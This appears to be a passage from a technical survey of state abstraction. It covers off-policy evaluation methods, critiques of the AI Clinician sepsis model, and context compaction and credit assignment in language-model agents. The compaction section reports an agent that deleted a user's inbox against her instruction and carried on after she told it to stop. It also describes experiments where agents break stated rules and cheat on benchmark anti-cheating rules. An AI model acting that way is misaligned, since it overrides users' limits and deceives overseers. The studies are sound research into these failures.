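A later method learns the abstraction. Pavse and Hanna (2023), in *State-Action Similarity-Based Representations for Off-Policy Evaluation*, train an encoder for pairs of states and actions, then run fitted Q-evaluation on its output. The distance between two pairs, x and y, is

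d(x,y) = |r(x) − r(y)| + γ × the expected distance between the next pairs,

where π, the policy under evaluation, chooses the next actions. Two pairs' Q^π values can differ by at most this distance. With rewards between 0 and 1 and exact calculations, grouping pairs within ε of each other causes an error of at most 2ε / (1 − γ). For ε = 0.05 and a discount factor of 0.9, that is 1 out of a possible 10.

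Because the distance depends on π, evaluating a different policy requires a new encoder. An encoder trained to find good actions may not preserve these values, and Pavse and Hanna found that other measures of similarity produced representations that could not express Q^π. Their distance can overstate differences in random environments. If a state-action pair leads to a reward of 0 or 1 with equal chance, two copies of it are 0.45 apart, since their next rewards differ half the time. The encoder may then keep identical situations separate, which wastes data but does not invalidate the bound. In their tests, the encoder led to lower error than other representations designed for evaluation. It also made fitted Q-evaluation less likely to diverge when π differed greatly from the behaviour policy.

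### Looking forwards and backwards

Hao, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Off-Policy Evaluation with Deeply-Abstracted States*, give two conditions under which merged data remain Markov and support an accurate evaluation. The forward condition is the model rule. The backward condition concerns how the data arose and has two parts:

- The behaviour policy takes each action with the same probability in every member of a block.
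- Every member has the same probabilities for the action and block that came just before it.

Under the backward condition, neither the past nor the recorded action helps predict which member of the block the agent is in. Block averages therefore weight the members correctly even if their rewards differ. The mild and severe patients violate this condition, because doctors treat 20 per cent of one group and 80 per cent of the other. If doctors had treated half of each group, the block's data would have shown the correct survival rates, 77.5 per cent with treatment and 65 per cent without.

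Both versions also require π to have the same action probabilities in every state of a block. Hao and colleagues ensure this by adding those probabilities to the representation. For the policy that treats only severe cases, this would split the block by severity.

The procedure alternates between the two conditions. It trains an encoder to meet one condition, then trains a second encoder on the first one's output to meet the other condition, and so on. Switching conditions can merge states that repeating the same one might not. Merging states in the forward step can make the behaviour policy depend on history, as dropping the doctor's identity did, so the backward step uses action probabilities that also depend on history.

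Repeated merging is meant to reduce statistical error. If the values are stored in a table, the bound on the error in the estimated Q-values is proportional to the number of abstract states and inversely proportional to the square root of the number of recorded steps. Going from 100 states to ten therefore improves the bound as much as collecting a hundred times more data. Hao and colleagues also prove that, with long trajectories, a further merger that preserves the Markov property cannot increase the main variance term of the Q-based and doubly robust estimators. They warn that losing the Markov property causes a large bias. This is consistent with the guarantee from Chaudhari and colleagues for every φ, because that guarantee relies on ground-level probabilities.

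Hao and colleagues compared their method with six alternatives in four environments over 30 trials. Two were Atari games, and the others were a landing task and a pole-balancing task to which they had added almost 300 irrelevant variables. Their method usually had the smallest error in three environments and came second in the fourth, Space Invaders. Fitted Q-evaluation did worse without merging states than it did with any of the abstractions tested. The approach of Chaudhari and colleagues was best in Space Invaders and worst in the other three.

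These tests favour merging, because hundreds of the variables were irrelevant by design. The behaviour policy also followed π except when it acted at random, 10, 30 or 50 per cent of the time, so its choices depended on the state only through π's preferred action, which the representation already included. Data from doctors who respond to something that π ignores would be a harder test. The theory leaves out errors in learning the encoders, and Hao and colleagues have no rule for choosing the number of rounds. They used four for the Atari games.

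### Encoders ahead of the evaluation

Recent evaluations often start from an encoder's output. *Distributional Off-Policy Evaluation with Deep Quantile Process Regression* (Kuang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimates the whole distribution of a policy's returns instead of only the average. In its application to sepsis, a separately trained encoder first summarises the patient's condition from 44 features. The encoder's design is based on the approximate information state, a summary of history that should predict the reward and its own next value.

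If the summary predicts both accurately for every treatment, it approximately meets the forward condition. If it merges patients who respond differently to treatment, the later steps depend on the mix of patients that the doctors' choices created. Estimating the full distribution of outcomes does not correct this, because the outcomes still come from the same wrong mix.

Kuang and colleagues check the policy by applying importance sampling to patients held out from training. Nobody knows the doctors' true action probabilities, so a second network estimates them from the recorded treatments. If that network also takes the encoder's output as input, the check omits whatever the encoder omitted, just as block-level importance sampling repeated the block's error of 67 against 80 per cent.

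Estimating the probabilities from all 44 features would make the check more independent, but long episodes would still limit the accuracy of importance sampling. In a simulated hopping task with up to 1,000 steps, Kuang and colleagues found that importance sampling and a doubly robust method had large and unstable errors, even though 90 per cent of the recorded actions came from the policy under evaluation. Methods that fitted values or distributions were far more accurate, but their estimates also depend most directly on what the encoder keeps.

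## Case study: clustered patient states in sepsis treatment

Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Intensive-care doctors treat it partly with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure by narrowing blood vessels. Doctors disagree about how much of each to give and when, and a hospital can't let an algorithm experiment on patients to find out. Several research groups have therefore tried to learn a treatment policy from hospital records. The best-known attempt is the AI Clinician, which a team led from Imperial College London published in 2018. It groups patients' conditions into 750 states, and other researchers have since examined most of the steps used to build it.

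### How the AI Clinician works

The records come from MIMIC-III, an open database of intensive-care stays at a Boston hospital. Ji, Oberst and colleagues (2020), in *Trajectory Inspection*, rebuilt the system from its published code. The main steps are:

1. Divide each patient's stay into four-hour steps, up to 20 per patient, and summarise nearly 50 variables in each, such as age, blood pressure, laboratory results and fluid balance.
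2. Run k-means on these summaries to get 750 clusters, and treat all records in a cluster as the same state. Add two end states, for patients who are alive after 90 days and patients who are not.
3. Sort the doses of each treatment into five levels: none, and the four quartiles of the doses that doctors gave. Two treatments with five levels each make 25 actions.
4. Count how often each action led from each state to each other state, leaving out actions that doctors took fewer than five times in that state.
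5. Reward survival with 100 and death with −100, and solve the resulting MDP by policy iteration.
6. Estimate the policy's value on patients held out from training, using a form of importance sampling.

Here φ is the clustering, and the weights come from the counts in step 4. K-means groups patients without testing whether they respond alike to treatment, and no other step enforces any of the rules that preserve the optimal policy.

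The developers built 500 models from different clusterings and kept the one whose policy had the highest lower confidence limit on its value. They then tested that policy on a second, much larger American database. The policy's median estimated value there was 84.5, against 56.9 for the doctors' treatment, on a scale from −100 to 100. On average, it recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than doctors gave. Mortality was lowest among patients whose doses matched the policy's recommendations. The developers concluded that the AI Clinician's choices were on average reliably better than the doctors'.

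One of the team's checks measured how much this conclusion depended on the clusters. For importance sampling, the team had estimated the doctors' action probabilities separately for each cluster. In the check, they kept the AI policy fixed and re-estimated these probabilities with 500 different clusterings. The lower limit for the AI policy exceeded the upper limit for the doctors in 66.4 per cent of the clusterings, and in the other third the policy no longer had a clear advantage.

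### Same patients, different clusters

In *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (2018), Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues studied the same kind of model on 19,275 patients from MIMIC-III. The team included three of the AI Clinician's five developers. They clustered the patients' measurements into 100 states, learned a policy, and repeated the process four times with new random starting centres for k-means. The recommended treatments agreed with those of the first run only 26 ± 5 per cent of the time. With 200 clusters, agreement with the first run fell to 14 ± 2 per cent. Two policies that each picked one of the 25 actions at random would agree 4 per cent of the time.

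A new random start moves some patients to different clusters, which changes the averages in each cluster. When two treatments have nearly the same estimated value, a small change in the averages can reverse their ranking. Low agreement therefore doesn't prove that the policies differ in quality, since they could disagree about most patients and still save the same number. But a doctor who received one of these recommendations could not tell whether it reflected the patient's condition or the random start.

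In a separate experiment with 750 clusters, Gottesman and colleagues asked whether the records could show which policy was better. They split the patients 50 times into a training set and a test set. With a discount factor of 0.95 and an average stay of 13 steps, the value of a policy is roughly

0.95¹³ × (100 − 200m),

where m is the mortality rate. The actual rate of 21 per cent gives a value of about 30, and a rate of zero gives about 51. The clustered model valued its own policy at about 70. To reach that figure, every patient would have to survive and leave in about half the usual time.

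Importance sampling did not provide a reliable alternative. A test patient counted only if every recorded decision matched the learned policy, and on average only 25 of the 3,855 test patients qualified. These patients stayed for an average of 3.7 steps. Even for a policy that always takes the doctors' most common action, only 167 patients qualified. The basic estimates were many orders of magnitude outside the possible range. A version that rescales the weights gave more plausible numbers, but it ranked never treating anyone as the best policy, because the patients who received neither treatment were less ill to begin with. A doubly robust version, which relied partly on the optimistic clustered model, put the learned policy ahead of the doctors, but the advantage disappeared when Gottesman and colleagues used the version without the model.

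They also plotted mortality against the gap between actual and recommended doses. Mortality was lowest where the gap was zero, as the AI Clinician's developers had found, but the plots looked much the same for a policy that picks doses at random and for one that never treats. Sicker patients receive larger doses, so mortality rises with the dose whatever a policy recommends. Most dose levels are also tiny compared with the largest, so most recommendations are close to zero on the scale of the plot. Low mortality among patients with matching doses is therefore weak evidence for a policy.

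### The critique and the developers' reply

Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, attacked both the system and the claims made for it. The developers answered a month later, in Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019), *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. The main points were:

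| Issue | Jeter and colleagues | Komorowski and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Never treating | In most of the 500 models, giving no drugs scores higher than the doctors' care | That score covers only patients who received no drugs, who are the healthiest |
| Deaths despite good care | They count against the doctors but hardly at all against a policy that would have acted differently | Where the two differ, the data reveal little about either, whoever was right |
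| Reward | A reward for survival alone hides the link between blood pressure and the need for treatment | Better short-term measurements can go with worse survival, and survival is what matters to patients |
| Four-hour steps | Blood pressure can fall, prompt treatment and recover within one step, so the record pairs normal pressure with a vasopressor | Four hours is coarse, but a first compromise with the available data |
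| Fit of the transition model | The developers published no evidence of it | Simulated mortality is 22.47% and actual mortality 22.5%; simulated stays last 14.51 steps and actual ones 14.42 |
| Unusual advice | Two-thirds of the patients never received vasopressors and had no need of the system | Doctors' practice is not a gold standard, and in 513 of 750 states they took the advised action more than 5% of the time |
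| Second database | Giving too little fluid nearly doubled mortality in the first database and had no effect in the second | Trials have not settled whether restricting fluid does harm |

Jeter and colleagues also built their own version, with one-hour time steps and data from 5,366 patients who had all received both treatments. They showed one patient whose blood pressure stayed dangerously low for hours while the learned policy recommended no treatment. The original developers fairly objected that results from a different model, trained on different patients, are weak evidence about theirs, and that one patient's case proves nothing about either model.

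The developers' defence on never treating is only half convincing. Their explanation agrees with what Gottesman and colleagues had found, but they also argue that the AI policy must be free of the same bias because it recommends more vasopressor than doctors gave. This does not follow, because the weights favour patients whose whole course of treatment happened to match the policy, and these patients can be unusual in other ways, such as having very short stays. The developers did soften the policy so that every patient would count, by letting it take some other action 1 per cent of the time. But that 1 per cent is spread over 24 actions, which makes each of them 2,376 times less probable than the recommended one, so a patient with a single mismatch usually still counts for very little.

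The reply also weakens the developers' own argument from matching doses. They had averaged the gap between the given and advised doses over each patient's stay, so a patient who received a litre more than advised and later a litre less counted as a perfect match. Outside the 513 states, there are another 237, nearly a third of the total, where doctors took the advised action at most 5 per cent of the time. Komorowski and colleagues describe the system as a proof of concept that is "nowhere near ready" for use as a medical device.

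### Simulated patients compared with their records

Ji and colleagues later examined how well the transition model fits and how rare its recommended treatments are. They used their rebuilt version to simulate what would happen to particular patients and compared the results with the hospital's notes. They looked for patients who would receive surprisingly aggressive treatment and for patients with surprisingly good predicted outcomes.

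The first patient was recovering well from heart surgery. Her state occurred 632 times in the training data. Doctors most often gave about 30 millilitres of fluid and no vasopressor in that state, with 161 records. The policy recommended 848 millilitres and a vasopressor, which doctors had chosen six times. All six of those patients survived, compared with 148 of the 161. But if both treatments had a 92 per cent survival rate, all six would still survive 60 per cent of the time. The minimum of five records per action was too low to exclude this comparison.

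In other states too, the policy recommended actions that doctors had rarely taken. In the 100 states where the recommended action was rarest, doctors had taken it 1.5 per cent of the time, or about six times per state. Their usual choice included no vasopressor in 99 of these states, while the policy recommended one in 87. The 100 states account for 26 per cent of all transitions in the training data.

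The second patient had collapsed because of a large tumour in the lung and later died. All five simulated courses ended in survival, two of them within four hours. Fluids and vasopressors could not have removed the tumour, and none of the variables used to form the clusters recorded it.

The early endings come from how the data were prepared. The records stop after 20 steps, and for patients still in intensive care, the code adds a transition straight to survival or death, as if they had left then. Because the clusters do not include the step number, these endings can occur at any point in the modeled stay, not only at step 20.

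A simple case shows why the developers' test of fit missed this. Suppose every stay lasts exactly 20 steps and all patients share one state. Estimating from counts then gives a 1 in 20 chance of leaving at each step. Simulated stays would have the correct average of 20 steps, but 23 per cent of them would end within the first five. Ji and colleagues make the same point about the developers' figures of 14.51 and 14.42. The averages agree, but the distribution of simulated lengths falls steadily from the first step, while the real distribution has a hump.

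Simulated patients are also often discharged while still on vasopressors, although doctors normally wean patients off the drugs and then watch them before discharge. Among the simulated stays that ended in discharge and survival, 52.8 per cent ended on a vasopressor, compared with 4.9 per cent of the real ones. The four-hour steps may contribute, because each step records the highest dose given, so a patient who needed the drug only at the start of the last step appears to leave on it. A few such records are enough for policy iteration to select vasopressors as a way to reach discharge.

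### A learned encoder in place of clusters

The sensitivity remains when a neural network replaces k-means. In *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Ready for Practical Applications in Healthcare?*, Lu, Shahn and colleagues trained a deep form of Q-learning on data from 7,956 sepsis patients in MIMIC-III, using an encoder to summarise each patient's history. They changed one design choice at a time and compared the treatments the resulting policies recommended for the same test patients. They tried two encoders, an LSTM and a GRU, which are similar networks for reading sequences, and nobody had a medical or statistical reason to prefer either.

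| Who decides | Share of steps without a vasopressor, one-hour steps | Share of steps without a vasopressor, four-hour steps |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 84% | 74% |
| Policy with LSTM encoder | 40% | 29% |
| Policy with GRU encoder | 23% | 17% |
| Policy with LSTM encoder, past treatment left out | 0% | – |
| Policy with GRU encoder, past treatment left out | 1% | – |

The LSTM policy's share ranged from 27 to 48 per cent when only the random seed changed. These policies had similar estimated values, so the evaluation gave no reason to prefer one. Policies trained on long-term rewards varied even more between seeds than those trained on hourly changes in the predicted risk of death. The AI Clinician's reward is also long-term, since it comes only at the end of a stay.

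Lu and colleagues make one firm recommendation from these results, to include past treatment in the state. Large amounts of fluid and vasopressor do lasting harm, so doctors limit further doses for patients who have already had a lot. Those patients also tend to do worse, and they account for many of the untreated steps in the records. If the state leaves out past doses, withholding treatment therefore looks dangerous, and the policy treats every patient all the time. Three earlier deep-learning studies of sepsis had left past treatment out.

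Even the policies that included it recommended aggressive treatment for the wrong patients. They were five to seven times as likely as doctors to give vasopressors to patients with mild organ failure, and they rarely gave the highest doses to the most severely ill. Gottesman and colleagues had seen the second pattern in their own policies. Most of the sickest patients receive aggressive treatment and many of them die, so a treatment they rarely received looks better in the data than the aggressive one.

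### From patients to a benchmark

Choudhary, Gupta and Thomas, in *ICU-Sepsis*, later turned the clustered model into a standard test problem for learning algorithms. They followed the AI Clinician's procedure and got 716 states. Survival earns 1, death earns 0, and there is no discounting, so a policy's value is the probability that a patient survives. That probability is 0.78 both for choosing actions at random and for the doctors' estimated policy, and 0.88 for the optimal policy.

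Random treatment does as well as doctors mostly because of the benchmark's design. In each state, the benchmark permits only actions that doctors took more than about 20 times, and it replaces any other choice with a random permitted one. "Random" therefore means picking among treatments that doctors often gave to patients with similar measurements. Doctors also respond to details that the clusters leave out, and a model based only on the clusters doesn't capture any benefit from this.

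The AI Clinician had used a limit of five records instead of 20. When Choudhary and colleagues restored that limit, the optimal policy's survival rate rose to 0.96 and its average stay to 24.8 steps, compared with 13.3 in the hospital data. They suspect that the policy exploits rare actions that happened to turn out well. Removing permitted actions at random made the results vary more under the lower limit, which supports this explanation.

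They also built 30 versions of the benchmark from different random clusterings and found no significant differences in their properties. This is consistent with the 26 per cent agreement that Gottesman and colleagues reported, because two models can predict the same average survival and still recommend different treatments for the same patient.

Five standard algorithms needed about 100,000 to 400,000 simulated patients to converge, and reached survival rates between 0.79 and 0.86. The real database contains about 17,000 suitable patients. Choudhary and colleagues state that nobody should use the benchmark to guide medical practice.

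### What a proof about the clustered model covers

Gross (2026), in *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC*, applied a model checker to ICU-Sepsis. A model checker computes exact probabilities for every possible policy instead of estimating them from samples. The probability of survival ranges from 0.633 to 0.8751, depending on the policy. Under any policy, at least 5 per cent of patients die without ever entering a state of severe organ failure.

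These results hold for the benchmark's table of transition probabilities, but that table is an estimate. With the limit of five records, the same method would establish a maximum near 0.96. The results cover only fluids and vasopressors, as doctors used them in one hospital between 2001 and 2012. A different antibiotic or an operation might prevent a death that is unavoidable in the model.

The maximum of 0.8751 is proved only for policies that choose treatment by cluster. A doctor who can tell apart two patients in the same cluster might do better with the same fluids and vasopressors, like an agent that sees the colour in the coin-toss problem. Treatment may also not achieve 0.8751 in practice, because a model checker does not test whether the abstract MDP is accurate. It would also have confirmed the return that the delivery robot's abstract MDP wrongly predicted.

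Gross also trained a neural network to choose treatments from the average measurements of each cluster. It reached the optimal survival figure of 0.8751, but it relied mainly on one input, the amount of fluid given in the previous four hours, which was the most important feature in 93.4 per cent of states. The survival figure alone would not have revealed this reliance. Gross suggests that the network may have learned to continue or adjust the last dose instead of responding to the patient's condition. However, Lu and colleagues found that a policy needs information about past treatment, so relying heavily on it is not necessarily a mistake. The network also had to distinguish only about 700 fixed sets of averages, and it may have used whichever measurement separated them best.

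Researchers also use the benchmark to test methods for off-policy evaluation. In *Prior-Data Fitted Networks for In-Context Off-Policy Evaluation*, Yu, Li and Zhou (2026) train a network for this task on many artificial decision problems and test it on four domains, including ICU-Sepsis. They report more accurate estimates than standard methods give when data are scarce and the evaluated policy differs greatly from the one that generated the data. They can measure accuracy on ICU-Sepsis because the true value of every policy is known. But its simulated doctors choose treatments by cluster alone, so the test leaves out the errors that arise when real doctors respond to differences within a cluster.

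### Clustering, missing variables and scarce data

Bad advice from a clustered model can have several causes, which need different fixes. The first experiment by Gottesman and colleagues isolates the effect of clustering, because the patients, the variables and the learning method stayed the same. One response is to cluster states by something more closely related to how patients respond to treatment than raw measurements are. For policies that are sensitive to design choices, Lu and colleagues propose looking for situations where many versions of the policy agree and having experts check only those recommendations.

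Every clustering of the same variables leaves out the lung tumour, so all of the clusterings could agree and still be wrong. Recording the same variables for more patients would not help. Gottesman and colleagues point out that no statistical test can establish that a dataset includes everything that influenced both the treatment and the outcome, and they advise asking clinicians what is missing.

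A recorded variable can cause the same problem if the clusters group together patients who differ on it. Severity scores are in the data, but a cluster can still mix mild and severe cases, as in the earlier example where treatment seemed harmful. An engineer can check for this by comparing the severity of treated and untreated patients within each cluster, but can't make that comparison for a variable nobody recorded.

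Scarce data caused the comparison between six patients and 161. More records would correct it, and until they exist, a higher minimum count at least removes the least reliable actions. The number of clusters also affects how many records there are for each pair of state and action. About 17,000 patients with 13 steps each provide some 220,000 records, or about 12 per pair if divided evenly among 750 states and 25 actions. With 100 clusters, there would be 88 per pair, but each cluster would mix more varied patients.

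Refitting the policy on resampled patients, with the clusters fixed, shows how much the recommended treatments depend on having few records. Redrawing the clusters for the same patients and refitting shows how much the recommendations depend on φ, though neither comparison would have revealed the tumour.

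## Summarised histories and grouped steps in language-model agents

An agent built on a language model writes a command, reads the result and then writes the next command. Everything it has read and written so far is its context, and the model can accept only a limited number of tokens (words or parts of words). Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* that a single long task can produce several hundred thousand tokens, more than many models accept. When the context is nearly full, most agent programs have a model summarise the work so far, then discard the full record and continue from the summary. Engineers call this step compaction.

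Compaction is an abstraction of histories. The agent has to treat histories with the same summary alike unless it can recover the difference from another source, such as files it has saved.

### When a summary is good enough

Subramanian, Sinha and colleagues (2022), in *Approximate Information State for Approximate Planning and Reinforcement Learning*, define an information state as a summary that meets two conditions for every history and every action:

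- It predicts the expected reward as well as the full history does.
- It predicts the next summary as well as the full history does.

This is the model rule with histories as ground states, so an agent that plans with an information state can still find an optimal policy. One of their examples is a machine that wears out, where the agent can learn the machine's condition only by stopping it for an inspection. The machine's condition after the last inspection and the time since then form an information state, however long the machine has been running.

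Most summaries meet the conditions only approximately. Let ε be the largest error in the predicted reward, and δ the largest error in the predicted probabilities of the next summary, adding up the absolute errors over all possible summaries. Subramanian and colleagues bound the value loss of the policy that is best according to these predictions. Suppose a task has T steps and pays 1 for success at the end and 0 otherwise. If the reward predictions are exact, their bound reduces to

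(T − 1)δ.

With 200 steps and δ = 0.001, the agent's chance of success is at most 20 percentage points below the best possible. With δ = 0.01, the limit is about 200 percentage points, which guarantees nothing because a probability can't fall by more than 100.

The definition of an information state applies directly to a written summary, but the bound does not cover a typical language-model agent because it assumes that the agent computes the best action from explicit predictions of rewards and summaries. Studies of compaction also don't measure ε or δ. They usually check whether the summary keeps particular instructions, which partly tests the first condition because an instruction can determine how good an action is.

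Whether a summary is sufficient depends on what the reward measures. Suppose a user wants promotional emails cleared out and may or may not have told the agent to wait for approval. Deleting at once is worth 1 without that rule and −5 with it, while asking first is worth 0.5 either way. If the summary omits the rule, and a share w of the histories that produce that summary contained it, deleting is worth 1 − 6w on average. The best policy based on the summary is to delete whenever w is below 1/12, although this is wrong for every user who set the rule. If the reward measures only how tidy the inbox is, the summary can omit the rule without changing which policy is optimal.

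### The deleted inbox

On 23 February 2026, Summer Yue, an alignment director at Meta, posted that OpenClaw, an open-source agent she controlled by chat messages, had deleted her email against her instructions. She said she had told it to suggest what to archive or delete and "don't action until I tell you to" (reproduced in Willison, 2026). Goldman (2026) reports that the instruction had worked for weeks in a test inbox. Yue says her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, which lost the instruction.

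The public evidence for this explanation is Yue's own account. Willison describes a screenshot in which the agent runs commands to delete old email while Yue sends four messages in three minutes, the last of them "STOP OPENCLAW". The screenshot supports her description of the agent's behaviour, but it does not show a summary that omits the instruction. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) describes the events as reported by Yue and lists a single press article. The extent of the damage is unclear. Goldman writes that the agent deleted the entire inbox, while the database entry mentions only an attempt to delete emails. A lost instruction also would not explain why the agent carried on after Yue's new messages told it to stop.

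If Yue is right about the cause, the weeks of testing could not have revealed the problem, because the test inbox was too small to trigger compaction. The agent always had the full history, so the tests never covered its behaviour with a summarised one.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, tried to reproduce the failure. They built an agent on the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, gave it tools to list, read and delete emails, and told it not to act without approval. Once the context passed 100,000 tokens, they compacted it with OpenClaw's summary prompt. They then sent a message such as "continue", which did not authorise any deletion.

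The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any of the 100 sessions, but deleted emails in 30 of them afterwards. Only 25 summaries included the rule, even though the prompt has a heading for constraints and preferences. From the reported counts, the agent deleted emails in 2 of the 25 sessions where the summary kept the rule (8 per cent) and in 28 of the 75 where it did not (37 per cent). The experiment shows that Yue's explanation is plausible, but it cannot establish what happened on her computer.

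### Which instructions survive

A long, confusing session could cause both a missing rule and a deletion. *Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) isolates the effect of compaction. In the tests, an agent reads a rule, does unrelated work and then receives a request that would break the rule, such as emailing someone outside the company. Seven models never broke the rules while they had the full history. After the history was compacted, they broke them 30 per cent of the time, compared with 47 per cent when they had never seen a rule.

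For one model, GLM-5.1, Chen also edited the summaries. The agent broke the rule 60 per cent of the time when the summary omitted it, but never when Chen put the rule back into the same summary. It also never broke the rule in a long context without compaction. For this model, therefore, omitting the rule caused the violations.

Chen then had one model write the summary and another act on it. The figures are the shares of episodes in which the agent broke the rule:

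| Summary written by | DeepSeek acts | GLM acts | Claude acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 93% | 53% | 33% |
| GLM | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| Claude | 60% | 53% | 47% |

Chen concludes that the summariser causes the failure, not the agent. GLM's summaries led to few violations whichever model acted on them. With DeepSeek's summaries, however, the violation rate ranged from 33 to 93 per cent depending on the acting model, so the agent mattered too. Each figure comes from only 15 episodes.

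Compaction raised the violation rate by 50 percentage points for company rules, such as a $100 spending limit, but by only 6 points for general safety norms, such as not revealing personal data. Models have learned to follow many of these norms in training, so the summary does not have to include them. Chen deliberately used short summaries, so the overall violation rate may not apply to agents with longer ones. As the word limit fell from 300 to 15, the share of rules that the summaries kept fell from 88 to 23 per cent.

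The other studies report very different retention rates. Wang and colleagues inserted 15 rules into long records of chats, tool use and online research, and the compaction methods kept an average of 17 per cent of them. No method kept more than 28.6 per cent of 126 rules that occurred naturally in coding tasks. Salle and colleagues found that summaries in 44 real coding sessions kept 81 per cent of 269 user instructions.

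The studies counted different things. Wang and colleagues mostly tested smaller open-weight models and usually placed the rule at the start of about 100,000 tokens, many from unrelated conversations. With only 10,000 tokens of tool use, retention reached about 90 per cent. Salle and colleagues included descriptions of what the user wanted built, and the summaries lost only 6 per cent of these, compared with 36 per cent of instructions about how to work and 37 per cent of instructions about what to leave alone. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, instructions about how to work were the least likely to survive.

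### Good scores without the rules

Salle and colleagues also measured how compaction affects performance on long tasks. In one benchmark, ProgramBench, an agent must rebuild a program that it can run but whose source code it can't see. The task has three rules against cheating: do not copy the original, do not use the internet, and write an original implementation. On average, the first summary omitted 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth omitted 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65. Each new summary builds on the previous one, so an omitted rule seldom reappears.

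GPT-5.3-Codex omitted 2.73 rules per summary and Claude Opus 4.6 omitted 0.51, so results for one model may be a poor guide to others, including newer ones.

This barely showed in the scores. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 performed about equally well across three benchmarks whether compaction began at 160,000 tokens or at 380,000. GPT-5.3-Codex did worse with early compaction on one benchmark, but not on ProgramBench. Salle and colleagues explain that the goal is fixed and the agent's work remains on disk, so it can reread most of what the summary omits, whereas the rules exist only in the context.

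The summary and the files together may come close to an information state if the reward is the benchmark score, but they do not if the reward also depends on following the rules. A team that monitors only the score would therefore see no reason to change the summary.

In the runs where agents cheated, they began before the first compaction, so these results do not show that losing the rules made them cheat. Salle and colleagues suggest that cheating could instead cause the rules to be lost, because an agent that is already breaking a rule may be less likely to repeat it in a summary.

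### Keeping rules outside the summary

Wang and colleagues propose keeping rules in a list separate from the summary. A small language model, Qwen3.5-9B, reads each user message and adds any standing instruction to the list, which the program attaches to every summary. The list retained between 90 and 95 per cent of the rules. They also asked the agent to choose between two responses, only one of which followed the rule. With the summary alone, the agent chose correctly about 54 per cent of the time, little better than the roughly 50 per cent expected from guessing. With the list, it chose correctly between 93 and 96 per cent of the time.

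Chen's version copies the rules word for word into the context after every compaction and checks that they are still there. This reduced violations to zero for all seven models and added about 47 tokens. The agents completed 99 per cent of permitted requests, compared with 90 per cent with the full history, so the change did not make them too cautious.

Both methods make φ finer, because two histories with different rules no longer produce the same context. They work only for rules stated clearly enough to extract. If a user shows a preference only through a series of corrections, the list may miss it. The agent also has to notice when the user withdraws a rule. Keeping a rule in view does not guarantee that the agent will follow it. When Wang and colleagues repeated the instruction after compaction in the inbox experiment, the agent still deleted emails in 13 of 100 sessions.

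### Comparing steps that look the same

Training can merge histories even when the agent sees them in full. A reward at the end of a long task does not show which actions led to it. In GRPO, a common method, the agent attempts the same task several times, and every action is credited with its attempt's return minus the group's average. A mistake in a successful attempt therefore gets the same credit as a good action in that attempt.

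Feng, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training*, add a comparison between individual steps. Their method, GiGPO, looks for states that recur across the attempts, such as the same web page, and groups the steps taken there. Each step's credit is

return from that step onwards − average return in its group,

optionally divided by the group's standard deviation. GiGPO adds this to the credit for the whole attempt.

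The comparison requires no extra attempts and takes about half a second of a six-minute training round. Feng and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, with eight attempts per task. The version without the division succeeded on 86.1 per cent of household tasks in the text-based simulator ALFWorld, compared with 72.8 per cent for GRPO. On the simulated shopping site WebShop, it succeeded on 67.4 per cent of tasks, compared with 56.8 per cent for GRPO.

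But two identical screens can follow different histories. Suppose the task is to buy a lamp and a bulb. Two attempts reach the same page for the bulb, which does not show earlier purchases, and the agent buys the bulb both times. In the first attempt it already has the lamp, so it succeeds. In the second it does not, and it runs out of steps before finding one. Ignoring discounting, the average return is 0.5:

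| Attempt | Lamp already bought? | Action | Return | Step credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Yes | Buy the bulb | 1 | +0.5 |
| Second | No | Buy the bulb | 0 | −0.5 |

Buying the bulb was right in both attempts, and the difference in credit comes entirely from the lamp. The credit for the whole attempt is also +0.5 in one attempt and −0.5 in the other, so the step comparison repeats the error instead of correcting it.

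*STAPO* (2026) includes the interaction history in the agent's prompt but groups steps only by the current observation, matching structured observations exactly and free text by similarity. *Hierarchy-of-Groups Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (2026) warns that grouping steps this way may bias the estimated credit.

The group average is a block average weighted by visits, so the averaging formula for abstract rewards applies here. The results about abstract-optimal policies are only an analogy, because the agent never solves an abstract MDP. The damage may be smaller than the example suggests. In this kind of training, subtracting an amount that does not depend on the chosen action leaves the average update unchanged. Over many attempts, every action taken on that page without the lamp would have the same 0.5 subtracted, so the subtraction would not make buying the bulb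 less likely relative to the alternatives.

Mixed histories therefore mainly add noise, which can be large with only eight attempts. The argument holds only approximately for GiGPO, because the average includes the step's own return and dividing by the standard deviation changes the weights.

### Matching the history as well as the screen

Grouping only steps with the same full history would remove the problem but leave few comparisons. A step alone in its group equals the group's average, so its step credit is zero. Fan and Liu (2026) explain in *Progress- and Reliability-Oriented Group Policy Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* that broad grouping mixes histories, while strict grouping splits the steps into small groups. This is the usual trade-off in choosing φ from limited data.

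Fan and Liu keep the exact comparisons and add an estimate of how much each step improved the agent's prospects. *Hierarchy-of-Groups* instead places each step in several groups that match different amounts of history, then combines the results. Feng and colleagues had suggested matching similar states where identical ones are hard to find, which would provide more comparisons but merge more histories.

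Another approach matches only the part of the history that records progress. *BLPO* (2026) tracks which objects the agent has found, which operations it has completed and how things currently relate to one another. It uses this record to assign credit without adding it to the agent's input. *Matched-Context Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) groups steps by a summary of the current state and a checklist of progress. In one ALFWorld task, the agent visits the same countertop twice with empty hands, once before and once after finding and moving the target object, and the checklist separates the two visits.

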